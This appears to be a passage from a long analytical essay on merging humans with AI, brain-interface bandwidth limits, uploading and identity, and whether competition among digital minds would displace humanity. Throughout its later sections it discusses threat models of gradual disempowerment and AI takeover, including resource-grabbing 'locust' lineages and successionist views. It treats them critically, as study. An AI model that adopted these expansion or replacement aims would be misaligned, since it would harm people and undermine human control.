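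### What Kurzweil, Musk and Altman expect

R&D World reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI by 2045, a date he gives in both *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). It also reports that he expects intelligence to "expand a millionfold" by then. A millionfold increase is about one doubling a year for twenty years.

The 2005 book also predicted human-level AI by 2030. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He added that most neuroscientists seemed to find estimates like Kurzweil's overoptimistic because those estimates relied on emulating a whole brain. Kurzweil's date looks much more plausible now, although developers have made progress by training neural networks rather than copying brains.

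But when the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, they judged more than half to be plainly wrong. The biological side of the merger is at an early stage. In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would stimulate and read neurons under the control of a magnetic cap. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company was still experimenting on mice and that the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up.

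Elon Musk gives a more specific reason for merging. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his explanation that Neuralink, his brain implant company, exists to create a high-bandwidth link so that people can be "symbiotic with AI", because he thinks fingers are "just too slow". Kurzweil similarly complains that smartphones slow down people's access to the power of AI.

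Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was more worried about conflict. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to dominate will fight, so people and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He described the alternative as humans serving as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fading away.

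Altman thought that the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were shaping what people did and felt. He wrote that it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. These would have very different results. A friendship with a chatbot leaves a person's intellect roughly where it was, and an app that steers its users' attention gives them less control. Being on the same team as AI also depends on the AI caring about people, so this kind of merge assumes that someone has already solved alignment.

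Altman is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, which aims to build a brain–computer interface with far more bandwidth than current ones. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". The founders told Core Memory that they would start by using ultrasound to detect neurons' activity and proteins to strengthen the neurons' signals. Chowdhry (2026), in *Merge Labs*, reports that the company raised $252 million in a seed round and calls its mission long-term. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

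### Ten bits a second

A faster connection to a computer helps people only if the connection is what slows them down. Faster broadband, for example, lets someone download a book sooner but doesn't help them read it any faster.

*We have to Upgrade*, an online essay, argues that people must become superintelligent before they lose control of AI. One reader objected that the bottleneck was human thinking speed, and that an AI trying to help would understand people perfectly well through speech. The reader thought enhancements like brain implants would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. After that, developers would have improved the AI while the brains attached to it stayed much the same, and the combination would be "basically AI systems".

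Zheng and Meister provide a number for the human side. They estimate that people take in information, think and act at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is enough to settle a single yes-or-no question. They count only differences that matter to the task, so hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word and about one bit a character, since English is very predictable, the rate is:

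2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

Speech at a comfortable 160 words a minute comes to about 13 bits a second. These rates might only reflect how slowly fingers and tongues move, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. Competitors in blindfolded speedcubing study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. In one record attempt, the competitor took in about 65 bits during 5.5 seconds of study, or 12 bits a second. The record holder for memorising a pack of cards managed about 18 bits a second. Cubers also tend to spend about as long looking as moving, which suggests that their hands aren't holding them back.

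The senses collect far more than this. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and nobody knows why so little of that information reaches deliberate thought. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second whatever implant he used, so a telephone would work just as well.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, and that including them would make the rate far higher. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are what matter in directing an AI. Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in the answer, gives a slightly higher ceiling in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, where he describes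 perception and behaviour as running at less than 50 bits a second. Even 50 bits a second would be only five times the estimate, and merging is supposed to help people keep up with machines that might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than they do.

A more serious gap is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that an implant could tap directly, though nobody has measured one. Jiang thinks a very large gain is unlikely, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain pace, and because much of the complexity of behaviour isn't deliberately chosen. Someone turning a face of a Rubik's cube, for example, decides only to make the turn, and practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest.

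Jiang also points out that reading more from a brain is different from letting its owner say more. An implant might detect a word that a person had decided not to say, or a feeling they would never have mentioned. The word counts as communication only if the person recognises and approves it, which takes time. An interface could skip this step to go faster, but then the AI would act on thoughts its user had not endorsed. A high-bandwidth merge could therefore give people less choice about what they do.

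Some supporters hope that information will flow the other way. In the 2023 essay *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Beren argues that brains and neural networks represent the world so similarly that fairly simple software could translate between them. People could then download skills and knowledge, and the only fundamental obstacle would be bandwidth. If this is right, the 10-bit limit might not apply, since the new knowledge would bypass the senses.

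Jiang replies that someone who received a copy of a pianist's brain activity would still have to practise, because that activity is tuned to the pianist's own hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes. This argument concerns physical skills, and Jiang leaves open whether people could download a language or a branch of mathematics. Even if they could, knowing more would not necessarily make them think faster. A person who had downloaded every medical textbook might still need ten minutes to reach a diagnosis.

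### A day's work at a thousand times human speed

Suppose that a woman and an AI system share a job that would take her eight hours alone, and that the AI works 1,000 times faster than she does. If she left everything to the AI, it would finish in 29 seconds. But some of the work consists of decisions that she wants to make herself. If *h* is the share of the job that she keeps, and *s* is the AI's speed relative to hers, the two of them together work faster than she would alone by a factor of:

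1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The table shows what happens as she gives up more of the decisions. The last column shows how many words she could contribute at 10 bits (two words) a second.

| Share of the job she keeps | Her time | Total time | Words she could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 minutes | 48 minutes | 5,800 |
| 1% | 4.8 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 580 |
| 0.1% | 29 seconds | 58 seconds | 58 |
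| None | None | 29 seconds | None |

If a person keeps a tenth of the job, she and the AI together work about ten times faster than she would alone but 100 times slower than the AI would alone. Making the AI even faster hardly helps, because her part takes almost all of the time. For the pair to reach even half of the AI's speed, she would have to direct a full day's work in under 60 words.

A perfect brain implant would change this only slightly. If she spends eight of her 48 minutes reading and typing and the other 40 thinking, the implant could save only the eight, raising the pair's speed from 10 times her own to 12 times.

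An AI merged with a person could work on other projects while she thinks, or prepare for each answer she might give, so more would get done in a day. She would still make a smaller and smaller fraction of the decisions. She could authorise a lot with a few words if the AI understood what she wanted, as a head of government can approve a huge programme by saying "yes". But she would need to understand what she was approving, and an AI that had done a year's work in one morning might struggle to explain it to her by lunchtime.

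### What people add to a stronger machine

Even if people slow an AI down, they might improve its work enough to be worth including. Chess gives the longest record of people working with machines that can outplay them.

In 1998, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The machines stopped both men from making simple tactical mistakes, and most of Kasparov's advantage disappeared. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won a tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters with powerful machines. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in running the machines and comparing their suggestions.

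That result encouraged the hope that people and machines would always be better together. But chess programs have improved enormously since 2005, while people have not. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so the results show little about whether the person contributes anything. Another reader of *We have to Upgrade* mentions "cyborg periods", an idea that fits this history. In each field, people are at first better than AI, then people with AI are better than AI alone, and finally AI does best without people. On this view, merging would work in every field, but only for a while.

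Experiments outside chess suggest something similar. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. The combinations did better at creating things such as text or images than at making decisions.

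A trial with doctors shows how this can happen. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let a random half of them use GPT-4. Those doctors scored 76%, against 74% for doctors with only the usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 could have done much better by relying on it more, but they didn't know when to trust it.

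These experiments used AI systems far weaker than the best ones today. As AI gets stronger, people should improve its results less often, unless they get much better at judging when to step in. The experiments also paired people with AI only briefly, often with little training, so they don't show what a lifelong partnership could do.

Brain implants might help people trust AI. If the doctors had felt GPT-4's answer as a strong hunch of their own, they would probably have accepted it more often and scored higher, though they would also have contributed less. The essay hints at a different role for people, as "something like the amygdala" of a much larger mind. The amygdala is a part of the brain involved in emotion, so people would supply the desires and machines the intelligence. That could preserve much of what people care about without requiring them to be good at diagnosis or chess, as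 long as the rest of the mind kept acting on what they wanted.

### Replacing a brain one part at a time

A person who merges with AI could avoid being the slow part by replacing their brain. Chalmers imagines tiny devices that each learn to do what one neuron does and then take its place, until nothing biological is left.

Chalmers first asks whether a person whose neurons were gradually replaced with silicon would still be conscious. If not, consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade away. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron, or an even smaller part, could end a person's entire experience. Fading would mean that someone could lose most of their experience while behaving exactly as before and sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would probably last throughout. He admits that nobody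 knows how silicon could be conscious, but says the same is true of neurons.

An uploaded copy of a person could be conscious without being the same person. Suppose a man called Dave has his brain scanned and uploaded without damaging it. There are now two of him, and it seems natural that the biological one keeps his house and his friends. If the digital one is only a copy in that case, why would it become Dave if the scan had destroyed his brain?

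Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, and after 100 months he is entirely artificial. Chalmers thinks it very plausible that Dave survives. Someone could answer that survival comes in degrees and Dave slowly dies over the 100 months, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in people's brains might be slowly killing everyone.

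Philosophers disagree about cases like these. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38% leaned towards the view that a person would survive being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere out of new matter, while 31% leaned towards the view that the person would die. Chalmers is unsure about sudden uploading but leans towards optimism. He would be happy to upload gradually if he had the chance.

His argument applies only if each new part does exactly what the old part did, so that Dave's memories and character stay the same. People who want to merge with AI want new parts that do much more. After 100 months of upgrades, Dave might have a different sense of humour, different ambitions and far more memories from his AI than from his childhood. Even if replacing parts with equivalents is safe, he might not survive the improvements.

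The philosopher Susan Schneider argues this point in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. Many enthusiasts for merging think that a person is a pattern, something like a program, and survives wherever the pattern does. But enhancement changes the pattern, so they need to say how much can change before the person is gone. Schneider doubts that they have a good answer. Someone who bought one enhancement after another might die in the process and be replaced by a more intelligent person. She is also less confident than Chalmers that artificial parts would support consciousness.

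If intelligence grows a millionfold, the figure Kurzweil gives, and the biological brain contributes what it does now, it will supply about a millionth of the total. Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the artificial part of an augmented brain would grow until the biological part was superfluous, so human–computer interfaces could amplify intelligence only temporarily. De Garis had already concluded that a mind like this would no longer be human. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* similarly objects that the outcome Altman considers good would end the human species, just as the bad one would.

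A better test of whether a person survives merging with AI is whether the added parts belong to her, rather than what percentage of the whole they make up. What a woman knew at five is a tiny part of what she knows at fifty, but nobody thinks the child died. A library connected to her brain might contain a million times more than she knows without changing who she is. But if the artificial part had its own plans and began to override her, she would have good reason to think that someone else was taking over.

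### Whether it matters how fast the change is

If every new part exactly duplicates the old one, the speed of replacement seems to make little difference. Chalmers argues that if Dave survives a replacement lasting years, he should also survive one lasting hours, and then minutes or seconds. The only doubtful case is replacing large parts of the brain at once, because no chain of intermediate stages links the old Dave to the new one. Chalmers therefore regards gradual uploading as the safest kind.

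Speed matters more for enhancement. Someone who changes over forty years has time to absorb each change, explain herself to her husband, and give up an enhancement that makes her cold towards her children. If the same changes happened over a weekend, she could wake up with tastes and loyalties she'd had no reason to adopt, and these would shape her decision about whether to reverse the changes. Slow change gives people more chances to stop, but it can still produce someone who feels little connection to the person she was. Vinge feared this when he wondered what fellow-feeling a vastly greater mind could have with its original self.

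How fast an intelligence explosion seems also depends on the observer. Hutter compares people who live as software inside a virtual world with those who stay outside in biological bodies. If faster computers speed up the insiders and their surroundings equally, the insiders notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. They could therefore live through an enormous acceleration without experiencing it as an explosion in their own intelligence.

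At first the outsiders could record the insiders' affairs and study them in slow motion, though they would keep falling further behind. The insiders might send them information as fast as the outsiders could absorb it. Eventually the outsiders wouldn't be able to tell that they were watching a society, partly because perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. They could carry on with their lives beside something incomprehensible if the insiders used a fixed amount of matter. But if the insiders kept turning more matter into computers, the outsiders would have to compete for it and would eventually have nowhere left to go.

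Suppose that the woman who shared her job with an AI uploads and then runs at 1,000 times her old speed. A transition that takes three calendar years would give her 3,000 years to adjust, so even large changes to her mind could feel slow to her. But a ten-minute phone call from her brother would seem to last about a week. She could slow herself down to talk to him, but each time she would fall behind the other uploads. She would also still be thinking at ordinary human speed when she decided whether to upload, and in a fast explosion she might have only a few months to decide.

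## The view that competition replaces people at any speed

Some writers expect AI systems and uploads to outcompete ordinary people for money, land and energy however slowly they arrive. If an intelligence explosion took thirty years instead of three, developers could study many more systems before any became dangerous, and people could see how the first uploads fared before deciding whether to follow them. These writers think the extra time would make little difference in the end.

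### A gentle takeoff that still ends badly

Raemon (2025), in *Nice-ish smooth takeoff with imperfect safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes most of what optimists hope for. In this scenario, capabilities rise smoothly, developers learn a lot from experiments on systems near human level, and superintelligence turns out to be somewhat nice. Defences catch any AI that tries to race ahead of the rest. The Earth becomes a protected zone, and something like property rights survives. The world lacks only a full solution to alignment and a global authority. Raemon guesses that most biological people would still be gone 10 to 80 years later, and considers 80 very unrealistic.

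The argument has five steps:

1. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so many lineages of them appear.
2. At least one lineage sets out to take as many resources as it can.
3. The unclaimed matter and energy in the solar system run out.
4. No coalition or authority is strong enough to stop the lineages that keep expanding.
5. Lineages that take more leave more descendants, so natural selection decides what the survivors are like.

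Copying removes the main limit on how fast a population can grow. Raising and training a skilled human worker takes twenty years or more, while making a digital one takes as long as copying a file. *Most Important Century*, a series of essays about the future of technology, argues that the ability to copy human minds could cause a productivity explosion.

Natural selection can act on very small differences. Suppose an expanding lineage starts with 0.1% of all resources, and its holdings grow at a slightly higher annual rate than everyone else's. The table shows how long the lineage would take to dominate.

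| Yearly growth advantage | Time to own half | Time to own 99% | Time to own half if everything runs 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 years | 1,156 years | 8 months |
| 5% | 142 years | 236 years | 7 weeks |
| 33% | 24 years | 40 years | 9 days |

Speed changes the dates in this table, but the same lineage wins in every case. The other lineages can change the result only by removing that lineage's advantage. Real contests would be less predictable, since an expanding lineage might meet neighbours it couldn't beat.

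Raemon describes several bad ends for ordinary people. They might die, be uploaded with doubtful consent, or have to leave their humanity behind much faster than they would like. Consent could be doubtful even if nobody used force. For example, a man who could no longer afford food or housing might sign a consent form for a free upload because his only other option was to starve.

Even if the first AI systems were kind, their descendants would have to stay kind under pressure. Raemon felt some of this pressure while playing *Factorio*, a video game about building factories on an inhabited planet. He tried not to harm the natives, but the only oil he could find was in the middle of one of their colonies. He eventually found another oil field, but it took a long time. A game is weak evidence, so he also points to real cases, such as settlers in North America who kept taking land from the people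 already living there.

One reader of the post pointed out that *Homo erectus* died out after competing with cleverer relatives, but that chimpanzees and gorillas survive in small numbers, partly because they never competed very directly with our ancestors. On this view, people's survival would depend on whether they had anything the machines wanted, and machines may well want the Earth's matter and the energy it receives from the sun.

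The dates are guesses. In *Factorio, Accelerando, Empathizing with Empires and Moderate Takeoffs*, an earlier version of the argument, Raemon allowed several decades for human-level AI to arrive and perhaps a few centuries before competition replaced people.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any machine wants to expand. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who might refuse to fire. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think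 that institutions' dependence on people matters more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could gradually end the dependence of companies, governments and cultures on people. A company that has a person check every decision loses business to one that doesn't, so companies stop checking. Wages fall, and so does people's spending. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and AI police don't refuse its orders. Culture could also become more harmful to people. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but it could now spread among AI systems that it didn't harm.

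One part of society could not easily protect people from being replaced in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Nobody is poor, but citizens depend on the state for their income and the state no longer needs them, so they have little leverage if a later government cuts the payments.

In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but make almost none of the important decisions. In the more severe one, AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, while entertainment and mood-altering drugs stay cheap. A pill that sharpened memory might then cost very little, but people would struggle to afford an upload, which needs hardware and electricity for as long as it runs.

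The best evidence for this argument comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes tend to be less answerable to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through half a century of large oil revenues, which suggests that institutions can last if people establish them before the money arrives. The comparison is limited because Norwegians still do most of the country's work and pay taxes.

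There are already signs of the pressure to hand work over to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who observes that organisations, whatever their original purpose, end up "giving more of oneself" to AI because the ones that do so succeed. This is an insider's impression, and it describes people choosing to use AI rather than losing the power to stop.

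*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence, which isn't guaranteed. Millions of people who had lost their jobs might vote for a government that shut down data centres, and they would still have the power to do so if they acted early enough.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50% chance that people gradually give up control of the Earth and die out as a result, though this is a personal judgement. If this happens, he expects that it will most likely be in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s, so "gradually" here means over less than twenty years.

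### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives reasons to doubt that uploading would save most people from being replaced, even if it made them as fast as the machines. It describes an economy of uploaded people who work too fast for anyone with a biological brain to compete. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, competition fills this economy mostly with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals.

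Suppose that an upload who is a brilliant engineer earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone who makes another copy of her gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies until the wage falls close to $1. A biological engineer can't live on that, and neither can an upload who costs the same to run but is slightly worse at the job. Even the copies of the best engineer earn barely enough to keep running.

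Hanson's economy contains minds that began as people, possibly billions of them. But if nearly all of them are copies of a few hundred individuals, the means of enhancement have done little for everyone else. It is also unclear how well the people who were copied have done. A woman might have a million copies, each of which works for an afternoon and then stops, with no time for anything she used to enjoy.

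Hanson has called the present a "dream time", because wealth has grown faster than population for a few centuries and people can afford to spend it on things that don't help them compete. For most of history, population grew until people lived at subsistence. Copying minds would bring that pattern back much faster than having children could, whether takeoff is slow or fast.

### Whether property would protect people

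People who can't earn wages could live on investments, since humans own almost everything today. If the economy grew enormously, even a small shareholder might become rich. This is a good reply to the fear of immediate poverty, but weaker as a long-term guarantee.

Suppose that investments earn 50% a year. A woman spends a fifth of her returns, so her wealth grows by 40% a year, while AI-run companies reinvest everything and grow by 50%. After ten years she is 29 times richer, but her share of the economy has halved. If the price of land has risen in line with the whole economy, she can buy only half as much of it as before. After 67 years, she can buy about 1% as much. She could slow the decline by spending less, but she would still need to buy food.

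This assumes that everyone respects her property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats were in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider whether people might become too weak to defend their property rights. But losing power doesn't always mean losing everything, since the aristocrats mostly kept their lives and many of their houses.

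People might also survive if the machines cared about them even slightly. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so a civilisation that spanned the solar system would give up very little by leaving it alone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive only as uploads might take about a trillionth of all resources. The same post allows that slight concern might not be enough if the machines were so impatient that a month's delay to their industrial expansion would lose them much more than a millionth of what they valued. People kept alive as uploads would also have little choice about their lives, since an upload that depends on others for its computing power can't decide how fast it runs or whether it keeps running.

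### Whether the competitors could agree to stop

Superintelligent systems might see where the competition was heading and agree to end it. Raemon accepts that this would solve the problem and thinks they would probably try, but is unsure whether they would do it in time and whether every competitor would have a reason to join.

Carlsmith took up the second question in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He expects people to lose to machines in almost every kind of work, but he doesn't think this settles what happens to human values. Parents who love their children can hire a guard to protect them, and the guard's work then serves what the parents care about. In the same way, AI systems could compete on behalf of people who were no use as workers.

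Carlsmith then separates two ways in which good values might still lose. One is the kind found in an arms race, where both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Both sides share an interest in stopping, and better technology might help them make promises they couldn't break. He is fairly optimistic about cases like this.

He worries more about competitors he calls "locusts", which want to grow and consume resources for their own sake. Most agents that reached a new galaxy would want to use it for something, even if only to make paperclips. A locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Nobody could bargain with it to slow down, because it wants to burn resources. Good values could have other handicaps. An honest agent won't lie to win, and an agent that cares about biological people has to protect them.

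The usual answer, which Carlsmith calls the strategy-stealing assumption, is that good agents can copy whatever their rivals do and then use what they gain differently. This works against a paperclip maker but not against a locust, because copying the locust means using up everything the good agent hoped to keep. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require substantial restraint on competition. He also finds this frightening, because anyone strong enough to impose that restraint could become a tyrant or stop people from discovering anything new.

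How much restraint people need depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. One reader of the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80%, and therefore estimated that letting locusts loose would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith remarked that people often tell him they are confident about space warfare. If defenders could hold a region against anything, people would lose most of the universe but might keep the Earth.

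Other critics doubt that anyone can plan this far ahead. A commenter on Raemon's post imagines someone who sees an early steam engine in 1712 and tries to make sure everything turns out well. They might foresee trains, but not radio or nuclear weapons, and a detailed plan would probably have made things worse. The commenter thinks people should deal with the problems they can see, such as the risk that someone uses AI to seize permanent power. *Success without dignity*, which defends a similar kind of muddling through, argues that once people have aligned AI of roughly human ability, the world will change so much that almost any outcome becomes possible.

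Raemon agrees that nobody could have planned the whole industrial revolution, but thinks an observer in 1712 could at least have noticed that everything was about to change. The critics are right that a detailed plan would fail, but they haven't shown that the competition would stop without one. Their case is stronger if alignment turns out to be easy and AI systems end up caring about people even though nobody could prove beforehand that they would. But that changes one of Raemon's assumptions instead of answering the argument.

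### Those who would accept replacement

Some people, called successionists, agree that machines will replace humanity and think it would be a good thing. The roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* illustrates this view by describing intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the claim that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" and the hope that "the children of our minds" will flourish after biological life has ended.

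Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, believes that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people shouldn't resist it. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that humanity's light, by which he means its understanding, intelligence and consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, took a similar position at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. According to *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life.

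Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, adds the condition that developers should aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to take their place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea that Faggella organised in New York. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that AI could just be a tool for people, Faggella told Carson he was brave to have come.

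The best argument for successionism is that our heirs don't have to resemble us. A farmer from 1500 might be horrified by his descendants' religion, work and families, but few people think the world of 1500 should have lasted forever. If lives matter because of what people think, feel and love, it is hard to see why a mind without a human body would matter less. Faggella, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, makes this point by saying that the permanent home of moral value will not be "opposable thumbs".

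As Raemon remembers it, when people say they would be horrified by a future full of unconscious machines, Hanson asks whether they are against anything ever changing. Preventing such a future would take a power that could police every mind that might spread, forever. That power could easily prevent many good changes too. Raemon accepts this and says it is why the problem is hard.

These are good reasons to think that a future of machine minds could be valuable, but not reasons for living people to make way for it. Parents can be delighted with children who are nothing like them without agreeing to die when the children are born. Even if the successionists who predict that replacement is inevitable are right, people can try to delay it, as they do with their own deaths.

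Whatever replaces people might also feel nothing. Bostrom describes competition removing consciousness from a civilisation that keeps growing, and calls the result a "Disneyland with no children". Raemon notes that calculators do arithmetic without feeling anything, and sees no strong reason why natural selection would preserve consciousness if unconscious software could plan just as well. Carlsmith thinks the question is open, because any mind clever enough to model itself might turn out to be conscious. If nobody knows, replacing everyone would risk losing all the value that successionists want to pass on, and a comment on *The memetics of AI successionism* points out that people couldn't undo it.

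This is a particular problem for Faggella, because competition doesn't select for worthiness. A worthy successor would have to outcompete every unworthy one, or somebody would have to hold the others back. People who want a worthy successor therefore need much the same limits on competition as people who want to survive.

The other main objection is that living people have not agreed to any of this. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future". *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* applies the same objection to companies that say they want democratic control of AI. It argues that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build machines that replace people, and that nobody has voted on it.

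A successionist could answer that no generation gets to approve the next one. But in ordinary succession, people live out their lives, raise the next generation and hand things over when they are old. If machines displaced people within a decade, hardly anyone alive would get to do that.

### When people would have to set the terms

A slow takeoff gives people more time to limit competition, but limiting it gets harder the longer they wait. After ten years, the lineage with a 33% growth advantage owns about 2% of everything, and the others could probably contain it. After twenty years it owns 23%, and stopping it might mean a war. After thirty it owns 84%, and the others can stop it only if it agrees. If governments spent those thirty years arguing, the slow takeoff would have helped people very little.

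People's bargaining position also gets worse over time. While companies still need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, people can demand a permanent place in the future. By the time machines do nearly all the work, people may have little to offer. The best time to make that demand is therefore early, when the danger is hardest to see and limits on AI look most like a waste of money.

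The terms would have to cover who may copy themselves, how often, and who owns the land and the sunlight. The details could matter a great deal, since a fixed sum of money buys less land as the economy grows, while a right to a fixed share of sunlight can't shrink that way. But if people could sell that right, many would probably do so when they needed money, leaving their children with nothing to live on.

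## Which would come first, superintelligence or enhanced people

The order depends on how long it would take to get from AI that can do all of AI research without people to superintelligence, and how long it would take to get from today's enhancement methods to people with posthuman capacities. The two durations are linked, because AI that sped up its own development would probably speed up biology and brain science too, though by less.

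### How long an explosion might take

Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, has published one of the few attempts to put numbers on the first duration. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine that AI systems have just become able to replace every human AI researcher, and that the supply of chips then stays fixed. AI can improve only through better algorithms and data. This is the quickest part of the feedback loop, since nobody has to build a factory. Their model needs three numbers:

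- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once AI does all the research. They guess between 2 and 32 times, with 8 in the middle.
- The returns to research, *r*, are how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done so far doubles. They guess between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.
- The distance to the limit is how far software can improve before nothing better is possible.

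They draw values at random from these ranges repeatedly and calculate the outcome each time. They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into that time. That is a large burst, but much slower than the hour-to-a-year singularity Yudkowsky expected in 1998. The ranges are judgements, and nobody has measured *r* well.

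The value of *r* matters so much because each doubling of software efficiency is quicker than the last if *r* is above 1 and slower if *r* is below 1. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy discoveries have already been made, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the last, and therefore 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2 times as long.

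In the table's illustrative case, software improves threefold a year before automation, the recent rate for training algorithms in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and automation makes this improvement eight times faster. The first doubling after automation then takes about four weeks.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Time to a millionfold improvement |
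|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 23 months | 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 9 months | 19 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months | 8 months |
| No automation | The same | 6 years | 13 years |

With *r* at 0.8 there is no explosion in Good's sense, because progress keeps slowing down. Software still improves a thousandfold in under two years, compared with more than six at the old rate. But a millionfold improvement takes about as long as it would have at the old rate, because that rate relied on adding more people and chips every year.

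GPT-4 was trained with between a hundred thousand and a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, which could barely answer a question coherently. A thousandfold gain is roughly half as large, counted in doublings. Nobody knows whether that much progress beyond the level of the best human AI researchers would amount to superintelligence.

The arithmetic also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But the researchers and their experiments would have to share a fixed number of chips. If experiments on large models limit progress, most of the extra researchers would be waiting to run theirs.

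### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks growth like this is very unlikely to last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he takes the hypothesis to be that machines will keep improving at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years.

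Bostrom gets a faster result in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a simple equation:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

Suppose design effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence, *I*. If difficulty stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, which gives exponential growth. If difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*<sup>2</sup>, and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, exceeds a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

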